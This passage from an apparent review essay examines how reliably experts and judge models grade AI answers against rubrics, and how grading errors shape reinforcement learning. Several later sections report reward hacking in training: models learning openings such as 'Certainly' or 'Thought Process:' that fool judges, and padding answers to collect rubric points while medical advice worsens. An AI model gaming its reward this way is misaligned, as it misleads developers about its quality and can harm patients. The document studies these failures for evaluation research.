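| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 (Sabiá) |

The two rows for GPT-4.1 show that comparing a judge model only with the experts can mislead. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another. On LiveMedBench, its agreement with physicians is higher than on HealthBench but far below their agreement with one another. Agreement among physicians differs much more between the two benchmarks than the model's agreement with them does.

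Like physicians, judge models can be strict or lenient. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the ClinConsensus items as met, whereas the two physician groups marked 51% and 54%. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient, erring mostly by crediting points that people thought were missing. Judge models can also disagree with each other. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same AI-written research reports. The models agreed on 78.5% of items (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of items about critical analysis but only 14% to 15% of items about listing things or going into depth.

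### Why matching the experts is not enough

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two judge models agreed with experts at kappas of 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 between two experts. Both models also passed a test that compared them with each of the three experts. The paper still does not conclude that either judge is adequate, because the test gets easier the more the experts disagree. In the extreme case, if experts marked items at random, a judge model that also marked at random would match them as well as they matched one another. The paper had required an alpha of at least 0.667 to 0.80 among the experts before a judge could be called adequate, and they reached only about 0.5.

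A judge model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not an upper limit for it either, although Yan and colleagues describe it as one. If two physicians each mark 88% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on 79% of items, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 88%. This could explain why the trained judge in ClinConsensus agreed with both groups more than they agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues had trained it on physicians' marks for answers from other AI models, so it may have learned to ignore individual physicians' mistakes. It may also have learned mistakes that many physicians share, and the agreement figures cannot separate these two effects.

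Judge models may also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Weighted kappa was 0.75 for one pair of examiners but 0.38 and 0.29 for the other two pairs, while three AI models averaged 0.71. The difference between examiners and models came almost entirely from three answers on a point that the marking regulations didn't cover. Without those answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The models evidently treated that point in the same way, but that doesn't show that they treated it correctly.

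*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rewording a rubric improves agreement. Its procedure finds the parts of a rubric on which five judge models disagree most and has another model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this raised alpha among the judges by 0.069, more than the same edits did on randomly chosen parts. The judges' agreement with human experts did not change detectably. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers set in advance. Clearer wording can make judge models agree on a reading of the rubric that the experts do not share.

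### Total scores and the choice of items

A developer who compares two AI models usually cares about the total score, which can be more reliable than the individual marks. If two physicians mark 30 equally weighted items with a kappa of 0.54, and answers meet about half of the items, the physicians will disagree on about seven items per answer. If these disagreements are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the error in each physician's total has a standard deviation of about 1.9 items. If the totals have a standard deviation of 6 items across answers, their reliability is about 0.9.

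However, disagreements do not cancel out if one grader is consistently stricter. GPT-5.1's strictness would lower an average ClinConsensus total by about four or five items out of 30. In the *Autorubric* comparison, OpenAI's research system scored 0.62 with one judge model and 0.77 with the other. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the top system's lead over the second was statistically significant with only one judge. Scores from different judges are therefore not interchangeable, even when the rankings are similar.

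The reliability of total scores varies widely. On LiveMedBench, the judge model's rubric scores for whole answers correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores. Each case has only about six items, so errors have little chance to cancel out. The rubric still did better than asking a model for an overall score, which gave a correlation of 0.26. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports a larger gain for answers about personal health. With narrow yes-or-no items, the ICC between its automated scores and those of a panel of six experts was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for a method based on broad principles. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), the average total from three human readers had an ICC of 0.82, which implies about 0.60 for one reader by the Spearman-Brown formula.

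In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' answers to economics tasks. Their agreement on the same criterion varied considerably from task to task, while their agreement on the total score was more stable. A rubric that graders apply consistently on one task may therefore contain criteria they disagree about on another.

None of these figures show whether the rubric contains the right items. Studies that ask experts about this report high agreement, such as the 93.9% for PRBench, where an independent expert accepted or rejected each finished item. But experts may accept items they would not have written themselves. They may also agree mainly because they accept nearly everything. On LiveMedBench, one physician approved 96% of the items and the other 91%. Yan and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.89, but their figures imply that both physicians rejected only about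 five of the roughly 33 items that at least one of them rejected, which gives a kappa of about 0.22.

A better test is whether other experts would include the same points in their own answers. Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases. An independent group of physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the rubric items on average. The physicians who wrote them presumably overlooked some points and may have thought others unnecessary in a short reply. The 11 AI models met 40% to 52% of the items across the whole benchmark, even when the stricter GPT-5.1 graded them.

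This doesn't necessarily mean that the models give better advice than physicians. Long answers have more chances to mention a listed point. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more or less detail, scores on the team's own benchmark rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Two graders can agree that a long answer meets more items without either thinking it is more useful.

### Grading what AI agents did

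Most of this evidence concerns written answers. When an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, its log is more like a patient's record, in that reviewers have to find the important decisions themselves.

In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read the logs of failed runs to find the cause. Among 310 pairs of reviews, 66% named the same responsible role, but only 40% named the same step. In 38% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. The students had the same complete log and had practised on 100 runs. Like reviewers of hospital deaths, they knew the outcome was bad when they looked for a mistake.

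Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when deciding whether single actions fitted the user's task. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), kappa was 0.81 for broad types of action but 0.44 for finer ones. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers judged whether any of a set of labels applied to each of 185 runs. Their kappa with each other was 0.75, and each had a kappa of about 0.63 with a judge model.

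Some high agreement figures come from reviews that were not independent. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for failed coding runs, but both annotators started from the same AI-written draft. *Counsel* (2026) reports an alpha of about 0.78, but its annotators assessed verdicts that a judge model had already given.

Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing items that a program can check. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on items such as whether they called a required tool or passed it safe inputs. A program checks every kind of item except whether the agent refused a request, which a judge model decides. The items checked by a program are very reliable, but a program can only check what its developers specified, so it would miss an unusual mistake, just as a hospital's list would.

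Graders in these studies mostly identified what an agent did or where a run went wrong. Judging whether a choice was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time would be closer to case-note review, and graders would probably agree less about it.

### What reliability is attainable

The ranges below are estimates for one trained grader with a well-written rubric, based on the AI studies and the medical ones together.

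| What the grader decides | Plausible reliability |
|---|---|
| Factual item, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose | 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Judgement item, such as whether a recommendation suits the patient | 0.4 to 0.65 |
| Total of many items, with equally strict graders | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Overall verdict without items | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The first range is the best supported. Nurses who checked American medical records against explicit indicators reached a kappa of 0.80, close to the 0.82 for Brazilian exam answers and somewhat below the 0.92 for clinical calculations.

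For judgement items, most of the agreement figures for physicians, lawyers and financial experts fall between 0.38 and 0.62. More practice may not raise them much. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict resolution and project management in conversations, and kappa was still only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

The range for overall verdicts is based more on medical evidence, but studies of AI give similar results. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which clinicians rating AI answers on a scale had an ICC of 0.43 and a panel of judge models had an ICC of 0.47. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the median Kendall's tau between two clinicians' rankings was between 0.38 and 0.57, so they put about 70% to 80% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

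The reliability of a verdict on an agent's decision under uncertainty will probably fall in the lower half of the ranges for judgement items and overall verdicts. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about four independent graders for an item with a reliability of 0.5, and about six for an overall verdict at 0.4. Running the same judge model several times would not replace independent graders, because each run would probably repeat most of the same mistakes.

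## How unreliable rubric scores affect the training of AI models

Developers use rubric scores both to compare AI models and to train them. A grading mistake gives an answer the wrong score in either case, but in training it also changes how the model writes later answers.

### From a score to a change in the model

The usual aim, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe it in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is to raise the average rubric reward, minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original version. Most of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically 8 or 16, and a judge model scores each one against the rubric. The training program then compares each score with the group's average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty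 rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the formula as

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It repeats this with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

Reviewer A scored the advice about the man with COPD at 88%, and reviewer B scored the same advice at 35%. Suppose the model wrote three other answers to that question, and A and B agree on the scores for those three.

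| Answer | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1.6 | 35 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.0 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 50 | −0.6 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 42 | −1.0 | 42 | −0.5 |

Training reinforces the first answer most when it uses reviewer A's marks and discourages it most when it uses reviewer B's, although the two reviewers differed on only two rubric items. Switching from A's marks to B's also moves the second answer from neutral to strongly reinforced, even though both reviewers gave it the same score.

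### How often the better answer scores higher

Suppose that the true quality of answers and the errors in their scores both follow a bell curve, and that the errors are independent. If the scores have reliability r, the difference between two answers' scores has a correlation of √r with the true difference in quality. The better answer then scores higher with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π

| Reliability | Better answer scores higher | True lead of the higher-scoring answer, compared with perfect scores | Scored answers needed, compared with perfect scores |
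|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 67% | 52% | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 71% | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 85% | 89% | 1.25 times |

In Britain, a single rating of how preventable a death was had a reliability (r) of 0.27. With scores that unreliable, one comparison in three gives the worse answer the higher score. Most of these errors are between answers of similar quality, so the higher-scoring answer is still better on average, by about half as much as it would be with perfect scores (third column, √r). The last column, 1/r, shows how many times as much data is needed as with perfect scores to tell equally precisely whether one kind of answer is better than another.

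Training depends on the reliability of scores among answers to the same prompt, which may be lower than a published figure. Suppose 60% of the variance in scores comes from some prompts being easier than others, 20% from real differences between answers to the same prompt, and 20% from noise. A study that pools all the answers will report a reliability of 0.8. Training compares answers only within a prompt, where half of the variance is noise, so the better answer scores higher 75% of the time instead of the 85% that a reliability of 0.8 would imply.

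Answers within a group can be very similar. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. When the reward is a sum of points, only the remaining criteria affect how the answers are ranked.

Comparing answers within a group also cancels some scoring errors. If the same judge scores the whole group, subtracting the group's average removes the judge's general severity and any other mistake that affects all the answers equally. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied rule-based checkers of mathematical answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question. By that measure, eight answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin concludes that averaging over the group removes less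 error than developers assume, though some of the correlation may only reflect how hard each question was. However, a checker that wrongly rejects all eight answers wastes the prompt but does not favour a worse answer over a better one.

### Random errors and errors that training reinforces

Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts. If 101 independent comparisons concern the same habit, such as whether to suggest a ventilation mask, and each has a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

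According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), when a checker marks each answer as simply right or wrong, learning depends on J, the share of good answers that the checker accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. If J is positive, the model improves at a speed that depends on J. If J is zero, the model learns nothing from the scores, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

Models can learn even when many of their scores are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, so that training favoured wrong answers to them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% correct on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. If half of the answers were correct, two graders who each made independent mistakes 40% of the time would agree on 52% of them, giving a kappa of 0.04, barely better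 than chance.

Some models are less robust to errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions. In another study, reversing only 10% of individual scores, rather than whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same J. With J at 0.3, a model trained to write programs scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

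A good final score doesn't always show that the model learned from the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on programming tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%. When both rates were 50%, the reward contained no information about which programs were correct, but the score was still 0.781, so most of the 0.869 can't be credited to the reward.

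Errors are much more dangerous when they depend on something the model can put in its answer. Suppose one answer in 100 opens with a phrase that always fools the judge. About 8% of groups of eight answers will contain one with the phrase, and it will tend to score above the group's average. Training makes the phrase more common, so more groups contain it and training reinforces it more often. A random error doesn't grow like this because no feature of the answer reliably produces it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted.

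*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested how unreliable scores affect training by building faulty checkers for simple arithmetic tasks. A model trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ended up with 0.6% correct answers, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. When the checker instead rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that earned the reward only half the time. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of these outcomes.

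Real judge models have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge model gave credit for openings that sounded like reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Leniency alone is not enough to make faulty work take up a growing share of the rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real programming tests that accepted too many faulty programs. The faulty programs' share of the rewards did not grow, because the tests still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones on average. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs.

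Asking a judge model to repeat a judgement will not reveal most of its errors. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for three separate verdicts on the same criterion, individual verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time.

Outcome bias might do less harm in training than in judging one doctor. If a grader marks down an AI agent's decisions when they end badly, a sound but unlucky decision loses points on that attempt. But sound decisions end well more often, so the bad luck mostly averages out over many attempts. The grading error would not average out if graders noticed only immediate harm, because training would then favour decisions that delay the harm.

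### What happens with a weak judge model

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. A panel of three still stronger models scored the same answers, but their scores were not used in training.

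Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical items | 83% | 92% |
| Macro-F1 against medical experts | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| New credits that were wrong, medical | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
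| New credits that were wrong, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model, best and final | 0.293 and 0.277 | 0.319 and 0.316 |

Reward hacking is the more likely explanation for the rise from 39% to 65%, because the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the model's HealthBench score fell after step 200. Models two and four times as large showed the same pattern. Some of the rise may still come from ordinary marking errors, which make up a larger share of new credits once a model stops improving and earns fewer genuine ones.

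The difference in agreement with experts was small. The two macro-F1 figures convert to kappas of about 0.53 and 0.60, and the lower one is close to the 0.54 between the two groups of physicians in ClinConsensus. A judge model can therefore agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other and still be unsafe to train against. Experts rarely grade answers that a model has optimised to get high grades from them, so their agreement figures do not measure this risk.

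The wrongly given credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of an item, credited something the answer had not stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Reviewer A made the third kind of error by accepting "a senior colleague" as intensive care. If a judge model always did this, the model being trained would get no extra reward for naming intensive care. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

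### When the rubric itself rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

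Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' content. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Like hospital checklists, rubrics cannot list every possible failure in advance.

The 78.4% could be too high, for two reasons. The instructions for judging without a rubric said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate answer, which is sensible but penalises exactly what training had encouraged. Also, no human experts made the comparison.

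*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal using criteria that physicians had written. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score on the usual case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and training had not used. These criteria cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

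The researchers attribute the problem to adding up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a decision about whether to call an ambulance, and it is far easier to produce. They showed this incentive by editing the model's answers from before training. Naming one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

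They then changed one thing at a time.

| Medical training, small model | Physicians' criteria | Case-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped so that all in a group must be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that fails it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

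Shorter answers did almost as badly, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the items helped, but the best version still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by meeting the items in another.

The same paper also reports that training the model simply to imitate the sample answers supplied with the dataset raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3. Its HealthBench score was about as high as with the best rubric reward. Imitation made the model worse at science questions, but it seems to have been the better method for medical advice here.

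These scores also come from judge models, whose verdicts sometimes differ. When two judge models compared science answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. But both chose the untrained model's answers more often in medicine, and the trained model's more often in creative writing.

The paper gives a different cause from Mahmoud and colleagues, but both can be right. A model loses no points for a failure that the rubric doesn't penalise, and when points are added up, it can make up for failures that the rubric does name by scoring well elsewhere. Judges may also miss the padding. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one judge model recognised only 14% of chatbot replies that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short.

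### Averaging judges and dropping disputed answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two judge models to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions, with eight answers per prompt. Each judge read the rubric and gave each answer an overall rating. In some runs, when the two ratings for an answer were far apart, the researchers gave that answer the average reward of the rest of its group. Its advantage was then zero, so training neither reinforced nor discouraged it.

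| Reward in training | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Average of these two | 0.307 | – |
| Average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all reviewers are equally reliable. When they are not, a simple average of their scores can be less reliable than the better judge's scores alone. For example, if one judge has a reliability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of only 0.46.

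Dropping about 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the better judge, but this lead disappeared when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, graded the same answers. The last version stayed ahead with both graders. It estimated each judge's confidence from the probabilities behind its rating and gave uncertain ratings less weight.

The score also varied erratically with the amount dropped. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the model scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt and dropping 5% should help. Chance differences between training runs may well be larger than the 0.009 by which dropping beat the better judge. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant across five runs.

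### The cost of dropping the hard decisions

Whether dropping disputed answers is safe depends on why the judges disagree. Across four runs, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers. Most disputes therefore arose because GPT-4o-mini was more lenient, and were not evidence that the questions were hard. In one example, the rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. The DeepSeek model had applied the rubric correctly, but because the answer was dropped, training did not discourage it.

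Liu and colleagues themselves warn that dropping cases could remove those in which only one judge notices a safety problem, just as only one physician may notice an unread blood test.

Discarding the answers that judges disagree about can remove much of the training data on hard decisions, even if few answers are discarded overall. If a tenth of prompts require a hard decision and all the disputed answers are to those prompts, dropping 5% of all answers removes half of the answers to the hard prompts. The remaining answers may also be unrepresentative. If judges disagree about answers that commit to a course of action and agree about vague ones, training will reinforce the better vague answers and leave out the ones that commit.

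Emergencies may be an example. In Liu and colleagues' medical runs, every trained model did worse than the untrained one on 132 prompts that clearly described an emergency. An overall gain on HealthBench evidently did not mean better answers to these prompts. The best two-judge version scored 0.034 lower than the untrained model, and the version with DeepSeek as its only judge scored 0.011 lower. The sample is small, and models trained with a single judge also got worse, so dropping can't be the whole explanation.

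Liu and colleagues tried to reuse the dropped answers later in training, but this didn't work. Sending those answers to experts seems more promising. Their medical run used 6,400 answers, and 5% of that is 320, which a few physicians could grade between runs. If the physicians also disagreed, developers could keep their separate verdicts and train the model to explain the choice instead of rewarding one side.

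### Giving more weight to informative criteria

Yazdani and colleagues took another approach, based on a method that examiners use to score tests. Item response theory gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Applied to a rubric, the model is

probability of meeting an item = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

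where Φ converts a value on a bell curve into a probability. A network estimates both properties from the text of the item and updates them during training. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of met and unmet items, so two answers with equal points can get different rewards.

On one small model, this raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. The method can also choose which items to check, and with half of them checked, the model scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them. On two other base models it made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each result comes from a single training run.

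When Yazdani and colleagues added errors to particular criteria, the method's rewards stayed closer to the correct ones than a simple count of criteria did, but the simple count did slightly better when they made the judge more lenient towards long answers. The method therefore offers little protection against the padding that the other studies found, although it produced shorter answers than ordinary training did.

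It also assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality. An item about a rare but dangerous mistake may have little relation to the others, so the model could treat it as uninformative and give it little weight. The main results count how many rubric items the answers meet, so they can't show whether the answers are better in ways the rubric omits.

### Whether reliability is a ceiling

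A model learns less from each score when the scores are unreliable, but this doesn't limit how good it can eventually become if the errors are random and there is enough data. The model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of its questions answered 72% correctly, so its accuracy was not limited to that of its rewards. If the errors were also random and there were enough data, a model trained on individual physicians' scores could become more consistent than any of the physicians.

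In practice, developers have limited budgets, so random errors in the scores can lower the final result. The penalty for drifting from the original model can also lower it, because training stops where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a noisier reward has a weaker pull. Gupta and Joshi point out that training for longer may not make up the loss.

Adding more graders can't remove the errors they share. In the earlier example, where reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.2, 37% of the variance was still error even with an unlimited number of reviewers, so the better of two answers would score higher only about 79% of the time. In the other 21% of comparisons, reviewers as a group would overrate or underrate an answer, and training would reinforce whatever those answers have in common.

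A judge that is reliable before training may also become less reliable during it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

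A higher benchmark score does not show that the rewards used in training were reliable. In one study, random rewards, which have a reliability of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. One explanation is that it had already seen the test, since it could complete 55% of the problems when given only the first 60% of their text.

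Occasional trusted scores during training help, but preventing a collapse takes many of them. In the arithmetic experiments, using an accurate checker on every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In a run as short as Liu and colleagues', experts would have to grade 3,200 answers to do that.
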